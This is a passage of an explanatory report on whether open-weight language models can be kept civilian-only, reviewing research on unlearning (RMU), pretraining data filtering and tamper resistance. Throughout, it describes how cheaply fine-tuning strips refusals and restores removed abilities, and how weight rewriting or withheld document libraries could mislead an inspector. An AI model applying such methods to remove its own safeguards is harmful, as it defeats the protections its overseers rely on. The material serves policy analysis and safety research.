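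A widely used method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which dates from 2024. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers, called a representation, that later layers use to work out the next word. RMU scrambles this list whenever the text concerns the forbidden subject. For a chosen layer, training reduces the quantity

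L(θ) = mean over forget set of ‖h(x; θ) − c·u‖² + α × mean over retain set of ‖h(x; θ) − h(x; θ₀)‖²

Here θ stands for the weights during unlearning and θ₀ for the original weights, which stay fixed. The representation of a text x at the chosen layer is h(x; θ), and the double bars denote the distance between two vectors (lists of numbers). According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the developer draws a random vector u of length 1 once and multiplies it by a fixed number c to get a meaningless target, c·u. The first term shrinks as the representation of forbidden text approaches this target. The second grows as the representation of any other text drifts from the original model's, and α sets how heavily the developer penalises that drift.

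In each training step, the program takes some text from both sets, computes the two terms and slightly adjusts some of the model's weights to reduce the total. One common version updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) also uses this version.

RMU works well by the usual measure. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports results for Zephyr 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, with c set to 7.5 and α to 1,200. After RMU, the model correctly answered about 28% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It still scored 56.9% on a broad test of general knowledge.

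But a low test score does not show that the knowledge is gone. RMU makes the model's internal state unhelpful when the model reads certain text, but the facts may survive elsewhere in the weights. B could not find out whether they do by reading the edited weights. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) lists as a limitation of RMU that weights are not interpretable by default, so the changes RMU makes to them are not interpretable either.

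### A stricter definition of success

In November 2026, Proud and Fram, two researchers at the AI company Reflection, published a more demanding set of tests in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. They looked for an edit that a developer could apply to an open-weight model after discovering a dangerous ability. The edit had to leave related skills intact and withstand an opponent who has the weights and tries to restore the ability. They accept that nobody can make recovery impossible, since an opponent with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. They aim instead to make recovery as expensive as possible.

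They define success by two conditions, which in slightly simplified notation are

D(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε and max M(f, a(θ)) ≤ τ

The first condition limits D, the damage to abilities that the developer wants to keep, to a small amount ε. The second requires the maximum of M, the model's score on the forbidden ability, to stay below a threshold τ. The maximum covers every attempt a that an opponent could make to restore that ability within a fixed budget, and every way f of asking about it. Proud and Fram also require the score to be measured on the weights as the developer releases them, after rounding to the precision of the published file.

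An ordinary unlearning test uses one format and makes no attempt to recover the ability, so a model can score very well and still fail the second condition. To check A's claim under this definition, B would need access that a refusal test does not require. B would have to agree with A on a budget, obtain the weights, try to restore the ability itself, and test the result in many formats.

Proud and Fram used geography and film directors for factual knowledge, and programming in Perl, an older computer language, for a practical skill. They did not use hazardous material. The models had between 67 million and 8 billion weights, and most of the work was on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

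### Facts that survived in other question formats

In the first geography experiment, Proud and Fram tested a defence by training two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about certain places and to give a plausible wrong name if someone removed the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?"

The researchers then used a much smaller model to generate possible answers and asked the defended copies about each one, as in "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada?" When the right answer was on the list, the defended copies gave it their strongest "yes" 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. This required no extra training.

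A weakness of this result is that the smaller model could supply many of the geography facts itself. Across all 159 facts, the defended copies picked the right answer 83.7% of the time, while the smaller model's most frequent suggestion was right 85.2% of the time, so an opponent would have gained little from the larger model. The experiment shows that the larger model could still recognise facts it refused to state, but not that it was a useful source of them.

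The RMU experiment gives stronger evidence. Proud and Fram tried 24 versions of the method on two Qwen models. In the eight that edited the deepest layer, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct sentence completion fell to between 47% and 60%, but the same models still identified the right answer for every fact when asked yes-or-no questions. All 24 versions also damaged the models' other abilities more than the researchers had allowed, so RMU failed both conditions.

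A short list of direct questions is therefore a poor way for B to inspect A's model. Even if the model cannot name the warhead a missile carries, it may still pick the right one from a list, which could help an officer who already has a rough idea of the answer.

### Perl and its neighbours

Removing a skill was harder in a different way. Proud and Fram chose the programming language Perl because they could grade it objectively, by running the model's programs against tests, and because it is closely related to other languages. They wanted the model to fail at Perl while losing no more than 10 percentage points in either Python or Bash, two other languages.

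When the researchers applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the model's Perl skill faded slowly and then collapsed. The model initially passed 93.9% of its attempts at 33 problems. Its pass rate had fallen to 45.5% by training step 367 and to 11.4% six steps later, so a developer would have had almost no time to stop at a chosen point. In three of five new runs with an automatic stopping rule, the model's Bash skill was damaged beyond the limit before its Perl skill had fallen far enough. The researchers then added Bash to the retain set to protect it, but all five further runs still damaged Bash first.

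Editing a single layer did less damage to other skills. In all five runs, Proud and Fram found a point at which Perl performance had fallen by about half and the other measured skills remained within their limits. They chose both the layer and the stopping point after seeing the results, which makes the method look better than it is. Editing several layers gave a clean result like this in at most two of five runs. Facts about film directors were somewhat easier to remove than Perl, and every choice of layers gave a clean result in at least two of five runs.

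The gentle edits, which spared neighbouring skills, were easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on 8 examples restored at least half of the lost Perl performance in all five of the clean single-layer models. The more drastic edits damaged the neighbouring skills.

An edit can also fail by being too small. Developers usually train a model at high numerical precision and release it at a lower one, so a small enough change to a weight disappears in the rounding. In some of Proud and Fram's early Perl runs with two other unlearning methods, the drop in the probability of correct Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the models during training. Part of the difference may come from the arithmetic used in testing. Still, a developer could measure an edit during training that is largely absent from the file users receive, so B would want to test the exact copy that runs in the data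 centre.

### Why neighbouring skills suffer

This damage probably occurs because related subjects share parts of the model. Wybitul and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment. They trained six small models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. In some models, they steered what the model learned from those articles into a small group of weights for part or all of the training. All six models were trained on the same text, but they differed in how separate biology was from other subjects.

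The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to its knowledge of other subjects at an equal level of forgetting. With RMU and one other method, the models in which biology was most separate had about a quarter as much damage as the most mixed model. With the third method, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower, and the margins of error overlapped. Steering the training may have changed the models in other ways, but the data and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the overlap between biology and other subjects within the model is the best explanation for the difference.

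This is discouraging for a civilian-only restriction, because military knowledge overlaps with subjects that A's hospitals and freight firms need. The separation that helped in this experiment also had to happen during training, so it does not help a developer whose model is already trained.

Some researchers hope to locate a piece of knowledge inside a finished model and delete only that. Proud and Fram tried four such techniques, and none clearly did better than untargeted editing. In one case, a targeted technique lowered a model's accuracy on film directors from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it began to damage related facts. Ordinary RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, but side effects were not checked for a reduction that large.

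An experiment with another technique could not show whether finding the right part of the model to edit had made the removed abilities harder to recover, as it had seemed to. When the researchers applied the same kind of edit to randomly chosen parts, abilities were also hard to recover in several of those models, even though the edits had removed less. B would have the same difficulty interpreting an inspection. If B's engineers failed to restore an ability, it might be gone, the edit might have made the model harder to train in general, or their attempt might have been too weak. They would first need to show that their method works on a model known to contain the hidden ability.

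Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training cannot by itself justify releasing a dangerous open-weight model today. Their evidence has clear limits, because they tested harmless stand-ins (geography and Perl) on models much smaller than the leading ones, and a larger budget might have recovered abilities that their attempts did not. Perl may also be unusually hard to remove because it closely resembles other programming languages. A narrow military subject that overlaps little with civilian ones, such as the settings of a particular fuse, could be easier to remove. Logistics and image analysis overlap more with civilian subjects, so they would probably be harder to remove, as Perl was.

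### How long restrictions last

Proud and Fram's result is in line with earlier work. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on refusal training and unlearning, and found that fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of training steps. Some methods are designed to resist tampering, and their developers often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers test these methods, the best hold for several hundred steps.

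The two figures are in different units, steps and examples, and one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, several hundred steps would amount to several thousand examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The cost is low in either case, as Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether an opponent would struggle to find suitable training data. A small criminal group might, but an army has its own manuals, records and specialists. EdgeRunner assembled 1.6 million examples largely from documents, using language models for most of the work.

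In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of how well models' refusals survive tampering. They took 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had already strengthened against tampering, and tried to make each one comply with harmful requests. For each combination of model and attack, they made 40 attempts to find the most effective settings. They scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied, and counted a result only if the attack lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

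Every model scored above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were also vulnerable in preliminary tests, where one with 32 billion weights scored 0.88 and one with 70 billion scored 0.93. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, although EdgeRunner's military training had left them almost unchanged. An army that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes may therefore remove some of the refusals by accident, but it cannot rely on this happening.

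The defences achieved little. One of the five strengthened models, which used a method called TAR, had a worst score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's. But it scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model, partly because it stopped following the required answer format. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

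In the most favourable result in *TamperBench*, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut one model's harmful score from 0.56 to 0.07. The attack was a much weaker one, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 98% harmless. Such a defence might stop a careless customer. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every tuned defence left a score of at least 0.82. The benchmark measures compliance with harmful requests, not military ones, but teaching a model to refuse military requests would rely on the same kind of training.

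Training a model to resist one kind of tampering may not protect it against another. Proud and Fram trained three copies of Qwen3-8B to keep refusing under a form of tampering they expected, and gave three others ordinary refusal training. Under the expected tampering, the hardened copies refused at least 88.8% of the time and the ordinary copies never refused. When the researchers used fine-tuning instead, all six copies had lost most of their refusals by the first measurement, after 8 training steps.

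### The best results claimed

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make one of the strongest recent claims in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They argue that ordinary unlearning suppresses what a model says now but leaves it just as able to learn the subject again. Their method first trains a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find which internal units the learning relies on. It then pushes those units in the original model into a range where further training barely changes them.

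In one experiment, the forbidden subject was a set of 20 invented authors. The defender had some facts about each author, and the opponent trained on different facts. The result was the highest score, out of 100, that the opponent could reach while keeping at least 90% of the model's usefulness. The defence reduced this score from 50.1 to 27.9 for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. It made almost no difference for a Qwen model with 9 billion weights (98.5 without it and 98.4 with it), and for a Llama model with 8 billion, the score was higher with the defence (86.2) than without (53.7). When the defender had used exactly the same facts as the opponent, the defence worked much better on the 9-billion model at a fixed point in the opponent's training. However, A could not expect to know in advance what its own army, or anyone else's, would train on.

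The method looked stronger on hazardous knowledge. After 125 training steps by the opponent, a defended Zephyr model answered 34.1% of the biology questions and 30.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 65.4% and 43.8% for an undefended one. Plain RMU did almost as well, at 34.8% and 32.5%, which is hard to reconcile with how easily Proud and Fram reversed their RMU edits. The two studies differ in subject and version of RMU, but also in the effort spent on recovery. Li and colleagues used a single training recipe for the hazardous questions, whereas Proud and Fram tried 20 combinations of settings in one follow-up test. Until someone outside the team searches for a better recipe, these figures are closer to an upper limit on the method's resistance than to an estimate of how well it would resist an army.

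Another approach is to make the restriction easy to renew when it wears off. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates a few large changes to the weights, chosen to disturb other outputs as little as possible. They report that it balances forgetting against side effects better than earlier methods. Fine-tuning still weakens the restriction, but the developer can often reapply the stored changes without repeating the whole calculation.

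Renewing the restriction after each round of training suits a provider that hosts a model and lets customers fine-tune their own versions, because the provider keeps the weights. It doesn't work for a downloaded model, because the new owner would have to renew the restriction voluntarily. State A could renew it in its own data centre, but State B would have to confirm that A had done so after every update.

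## Experiments on leaving military knowledge out of training

Restrictions that a developer adds after pretraining stop working partly because the model has already learned the subject. Data filtering removes text on the subject before pretraining begins. A model trained without text about artillery has no suppressed knowledge of it to recover, so an army that wants the model to have that knowledge has to teach it. Experiments on filtering mostly measure how much training that takes.

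### How filtering works

To remove a subject from a huge collection of text, mostly web pages, a developer needs a program that can identify the text about that subject. Having a powerful model read everything would cost too much, so the model usually labels a sample, and the developer trains a small classifier to imitate those labels. The classifier scores each piece of text, and the developer removes whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more text about the subject but also more harmless text.

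O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage document-level filter to remove whole documents containing biology that could help someone make a weapon. A language model first compiled a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A classifier could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

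Token-level filtering removes individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes, from within a document. Rathi and Radford argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that models can learn a subject from short passages in documents about something else. The early language model GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. A document filter has to discard the whole page or let the phrase through, but a token filter can remove just the phrase.

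Rathi and Radford tried two versions. With loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a blank placeholder also replaces each unwanted token, so the model never sees it.

### Measuring what a model has missed

The simplest measure is loss, which is a number for how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. A filtered model should have a high loss on the removed subject and a normal loss on everything else. Loss is hard to interpret on its own, so Rathi and Radford convert it into a compute slowdown:

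slowdown = C ÷ C₀(L)

Here C is the computing power used to train the filtered model, L is that model's loss on the removed subject, and C₀(L) is the computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A slowdown of 100 means that the filtered model predicts text on the subject only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the computing power.

Exam questions measure knowledge more directly, but models can often guess the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard set of four-option questions about hazardous biology, where random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. In a second test, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare the options.

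Neither measure shows how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge. Researchers test this by fine-tuning the filtered model on the missing subject and recording how much training it needs to match an unfiltered one.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine and tried to keep biology, the most closely related subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages. For the largest models, token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

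The largest models did little better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions after either kind of filtering. They did not get noticeably worse at other sciences or the humanities, although token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology. A judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers to common health questions from the public at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one token-filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

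The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little the model knows about medicine when training ends. Rathi and Radford separately measured how much training it takes to teach the model medicine afterwards, by fine-tuning models on medical papers. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1.8-billion-weight model needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, the unlearning method. It needed 3 times as many after loss masking and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. An opponent would therefore need roughly nine times as many fine-tuning tokens to overcome token removal as to overcome document filtering, although token removal's slowdown was more than 200 times as large. With every method, larger models caught up after less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining.

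The results depend on a good classifier. The best one disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford added random errors, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing far more text, but the model then gets worse at everything else. Military text would probably be harder to label than medical text because people disagree about what counts as military.

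### How long a filtered model stays ignorant

*Deep Ignorance* used larger models and a subject closer to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of the listed terms, 8.42% of the total. On questions about that subject, the filtered models scored about at chance when they had to rate each answer separately. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

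The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. After 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text, the models were still substantially resistant to learning it. O'Brien and colleagues report more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, most of which fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly weakened a restriction that the team had added after training. This matters because hospitals and freight companies would want to adapt State A's model to their own records without accidentally undoing the restriction.

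Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which an army could easily afford. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, and that anyone who can run 100 can almost certainly run more. They expect suitable training data to be a greater obstacle than computing power. The biology questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, but an army already has similar material on military subjects.

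An army might not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. They lacked the facts but could still use text supplied with a question, so an officer could attach a field manual and ask about its contents. A restriction added after training made the models worse at using the attached text, but no combination of defences held when the opponent also fine-tuned the model.

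O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider hosting the model could use this weakness by giving trusted users a library of restricted documents and withholding it from everyone else. State A could make the same arrangement for its army. A's declaration that the civilian model lacks military knowledge would be true, but the army would use that model with a separate library that State B never saw.

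The team also tried replacing the missing biology with false information, reasoning that a model trained on falsehoods would be harder to teach than one that had never seen the subject. Fine-tuning took slightly longer to work, but the false documents often increased the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false text taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

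### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter out text on a subject and also use that text to train the model against the subject. They again chose medicine, and removed the documents most related to it from a collection of educational web pages. These documents contained 20% of all the tokens. They then pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

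The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to lower each model's loss on such papers to that of an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. They applied RMU to models they had already filtered.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
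| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Teaching the missing subject to the largest model took about 20 times as much training with suppression as with filtering alone. Suppression changed the model's general abilities little, although it lost somewhat more biology knowledge than a model with filtering alone.

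The gain looks smaller when compared with the amount of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest one, with 1,030 million weights, was trained on about 20.6 billion tokens. Undoing the restriction took 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of that total. For filtering alone, the share was about 0.0005%. If the 0.01% share applied to a model whose pretraining had cost $100 million, the computing for the reversal would cost around $10,000.

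The same calculation for the smaller models gives between 0.01% and 0.02%. DETER's advantage over filtering therefore grew from threefold to twentyfold as the models got larger, but the training needed to undo DETER did not grow as a share of pretraining. An army would also have enough text to undo it. EdgeRunner's military training set of 1.6 million questions and answers would exceed 2.09 million tokens even if each entry averaged only two tokens.

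These figures seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, which depends largely on vocabulary and style that a model can learn quickly. *Deep Ignorance* used exam questions about specialised facts. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models well past the point of recovery, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with filtering alone, but by the end they did no worse than models with token filtering. The twentyfold advantage may therefore overstate how much longer an opponent would need to obtain useful answers.

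One of the side experiments shows that an inspector such as B could prefer the worse restriction if it judged models by their initial scores. The training program keeps a running record of recent adjustments, which it uses to choose the size and direction of the next one. In the main experiments, ordinary training and suppression each had their own record. When they shared one, the finished model initially performed far worse on medicine, but nearly all of the extra deficit disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing a record also did much more damage to the model's performance on biology.

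All of these costs are for an opponent who starts with only the finished model, and A's own army would start with much more. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a fully capable one. Instead of training the second model from scratch, the company could add the removed text back later at a reasonable cost. A could use the same procedure to turn its declared civilian model into a military one. Filtering therefore hinders a thief or a foreign army more than it hinders the state that did the filtering.

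### Why missing information is no guarantee

B would like a guarantee that teaching a model a missing subject would take at least some minimum time, rather than just a list of failed attacks. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that confirming the model contains no information about the subject does not provide this guarantee.

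The paper defines recovery time, τ(θ; 𝒜), as the number of training updates an opponent needs to reduce the model's average error on the forbidden task to a chosen level, ε. It depends on the released weights, θ, and the opponent's training method, 𝒜, and is infinite if no amount of training reaches that level. A certificate is a number B, calculated from some property of the released model, that is guaranteed never to exceed the recovery time. The property used here is mutual information, a statistical measure of how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero when, for example, the model's internal state gives no clue to the right answers.

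The proof relies on the fact that different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. Suppose that a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. Another model that multiplies by 6 and then by 1 gives the same output every time, so the two reveal exactly the same information. But training adjusts the individual numbers, and the same adjustment has different effects on the two models. One of them may therefore learn a new task much faster than the other. A certificate based only on information must give both models the same guarantee, so it can promise no more than the recovery time of the faster one:

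B ≤ inf τ(g·θ; 𝒜), taken over every rewriting g that preserves the information

Here g·θ denotes the rewritten weights, and inf is the lowest value that the rewritings can reach or approach. The inequality would still allow a useful guarantee if even the fastest version learned slowly.

Rosati and colleagues rule that out with a tiny example. The input is either −1 or +1, and the correct answer is the same as the input. The model multiplies the input by a single weight, *a*, which its developer has set to 0, so its output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. One ordinary training update changes *a* to 1, after which the model is always right. Any certificate based on information alone has to cover this model too, so it can never guarantee that learning the answer will take more than one update.

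The theorem shows that a developer needs a further argument, about how the model learns, before promising that recovery will be slow. It does not show that all real models, which are far more complex than this example, recover quickly. Similarly, in practice, filtering can make a model independent of a particular set of military documents, but training on civilian physics, engineering and geography may leave it well prepared to learn what those documents contain.

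### A second look at *Deep Ignorance*

Rosati and colleagues tested their argument on two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one with the strictest filter and one with no filter. They rewrote the weights in a form that left each model's answers unchanged, which took almost no computation. They then trained each version for 293 updates on 1,173 questions about hazardous biology and tested it on 100 new questions. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the number of updates, which is a median.

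| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After its weights were rewritten, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is an artefact of how the developers happened to write the weights.

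This goes further than the experiment supports. A model can memorise training questions, so the new questions are a better test of knowledge, and on those the rewritten filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one. With 100 questions and three runs, a gap of that size could be chance, but so could its narrowing from nearly 15 points. The experiment also compares a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered one in its original form. An opponent could presumably speed up the unfiltered model too, and filtering might then still make a difference. Finally, the result does not directly overturn the original one, because 293 updates on exam questions is much shorter training than 10,000 steps on scientific text, and of a different kind.

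The last row of the table is the most troubling for an inspecting state. After the researchers modified the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all of the hazardous biology, it learned more slowly than the filtered one. So if B fine-tuned a copy of A's model and it learned military subjects slowly, B could not infer that A had filtered the training data.

The objection may apply more strongly to DETER, whose main advantage is that it slows learning. In their main experiments, Glarou and Jaggi gave the opponent the most effective learning rate and schedule for each model, which guards against an unfairly weak attack. They did not test whether rewriting the weights would speed up recovery, and they note that they have not tried every way of modifying a model. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of a very small language model after unlearning, and the number of updates it needed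 to recover fell from 280 to 25 in a single pair of runs. If a speed-up of that size were possible on DETER's models and the rewriting did not help equally against filtering alone, it would remove most of DETER's twentyfold advantage.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A commercial developer has since left a military-relevant subject out of a leading model's training and measured the effect. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks amid growing fears that AI would make hacking easier.

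Moonshot trained one version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with material on cyberattacks and one without it, then tested both on exploiting flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the version without it, which Moonshot released, solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

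K3 was already good at hacking for an open-weight model. The US standards agency NIST evaluated it on a different test, ExploitBench, and found that it scored 32% and outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026.

Removing the material doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still scored 47.7 percentage points higher than K3, keeping about five-sixths of the full version's 57.2-point gain. An army that downloaded it would get a much better hacking tool than K3, which it could have downloaded a few months earlier. The army could also have used DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, compared with 81% for the released K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot's restraint did little to limit what was available.

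Unlike the interventions in the experiments, this one started from a model that had already been pretrained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning that the company trained the existing model further. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, likewise describes the two models as having the same base and differing mainly in this later training. Work on K3.1 Pro therefore began with a model that retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Filtering the data from the start might have achieved more, but Moonshot would have had to repeat the most expensive stage of training to find out.

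### Why skills are harder to leave out than facts

Moonshot's later training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This training covered hundreds of subjects, and the model improved at programming in general. Its score on Moonshot's own test of long coding projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Exploiting a software flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does with unexpected input, writing a short program, and correcting it until it works. Ordinary debugging requires almost all of the same skills, so a developer can delete every document about cyberattacks and still train a model that is good at carrying them out.

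Facts are different because a model cannot infer most of them. The setting of a particular fuse may appear in only a handful of documents, and a model cannot derive it from general engineering knowledge. If the filter catches those documents, the model will lack the setting until someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer in earlier research. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small part of the training data, but not on general tendencies that require no special knowledge, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

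Hacking lies between the two, since it combines some specialised facts with a general skill. Rathi and Radford point out a related weakness in their method. Their classifier looks for text about a subject, so it would miss any text about something else that also makes a model good at that subject. This is probably also why Proud and Fram had difficulty removing Perl without making the model worse at other programming languages.

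Much of what an army wants from a general-purpose model, such as logistics planning, image analysis and translation, relies on skills the model learns from civilian text and images. Filtering out military documents would leave these skills largely intact, and an officer could supply the missing military details in the request.

### What a military filter would remove

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out hazardous biology, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks, and the other two teams filtered out medicine. None of them tried to remove military knowledge as a whole. Some leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filter worked. An inspecting state could not rely on a statement that lacks those details.

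A filter for all military knowledge would be much broader than any of these. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded about one document in twelve to exclude one hazardous area of biology. A similar list of military terms would include "tank", "shell", "strike", "mine" and "target", which also occur in pages about aquariums, eggs, trade unions, coal and marketing. A classifier that used context could keep most of these pages, but developers would still have to decide whether to exclude a history of the Second World War, a newspaper report from a front line, or a textbook on explosives for quarries.

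In the medical experiments, removing one subject most weakened the model's knowledge of the subject nearest to it, and many civilian subjects are close to military ones. A thoroughly filtered model would therefore probably be worse at helping to treat blast and gunshot wounds, which might make it less useful to A's hospitals. It would know less about clearing landmines, and a lawyer with an asylum case could not rely on it to know which forces had occupied a town. It might also know little about the laws of war, so it would be less able to warn a soldier that an order was illegal.

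A developer could not easily restore these uses by training the filtered model to refuse selectively. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still recognise medical text, and that those filtered by removing tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. But the models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. Similarly, a model trained without any military text might learn to refuse every military question, but it would have trouble answering those about first aid while refusing those about targeting.

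A narrower filter would be more likely to work. A could list precise facts with few civilian uses, such as the design details of particular weapons, and remove the relatively few documents that contain them. Hospitals and freight companies would lose almost nothing, and a foreign army that obtained the weights would have to find the facts elsewhere. A could then reasonably declare that its model had not learned those facts from its training data, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model is civilian.

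## What became of civilian-only terms on downloadable models and exported chips

A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach a licence forbidding military use, and a government that allows a chip to be exported can ask the buyer for a similar promise. Both measures cost far less than filtering data or retraining a model. But these terms bind someone who already has the model or chip, often in a country where the developer or government has no power to enforce them.

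### ChatBIT

The best-documented breach of such a licence involves Llama, a family of open-weight models from Meta. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters on a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogue records. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, to process intelligence and answer military questions. Meta's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

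Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that the researchers compared ChatBIT mainly with Vicuna-13B, a civilian model also derived from Llama. ChatBIT got better automatic scores for translation and summaries. It also correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, whereas Vicuna got it wrong. Press accounts linked ChatBIT to an estimate of 90% of GPT-4's performance, but that estimate was for Vicuna.

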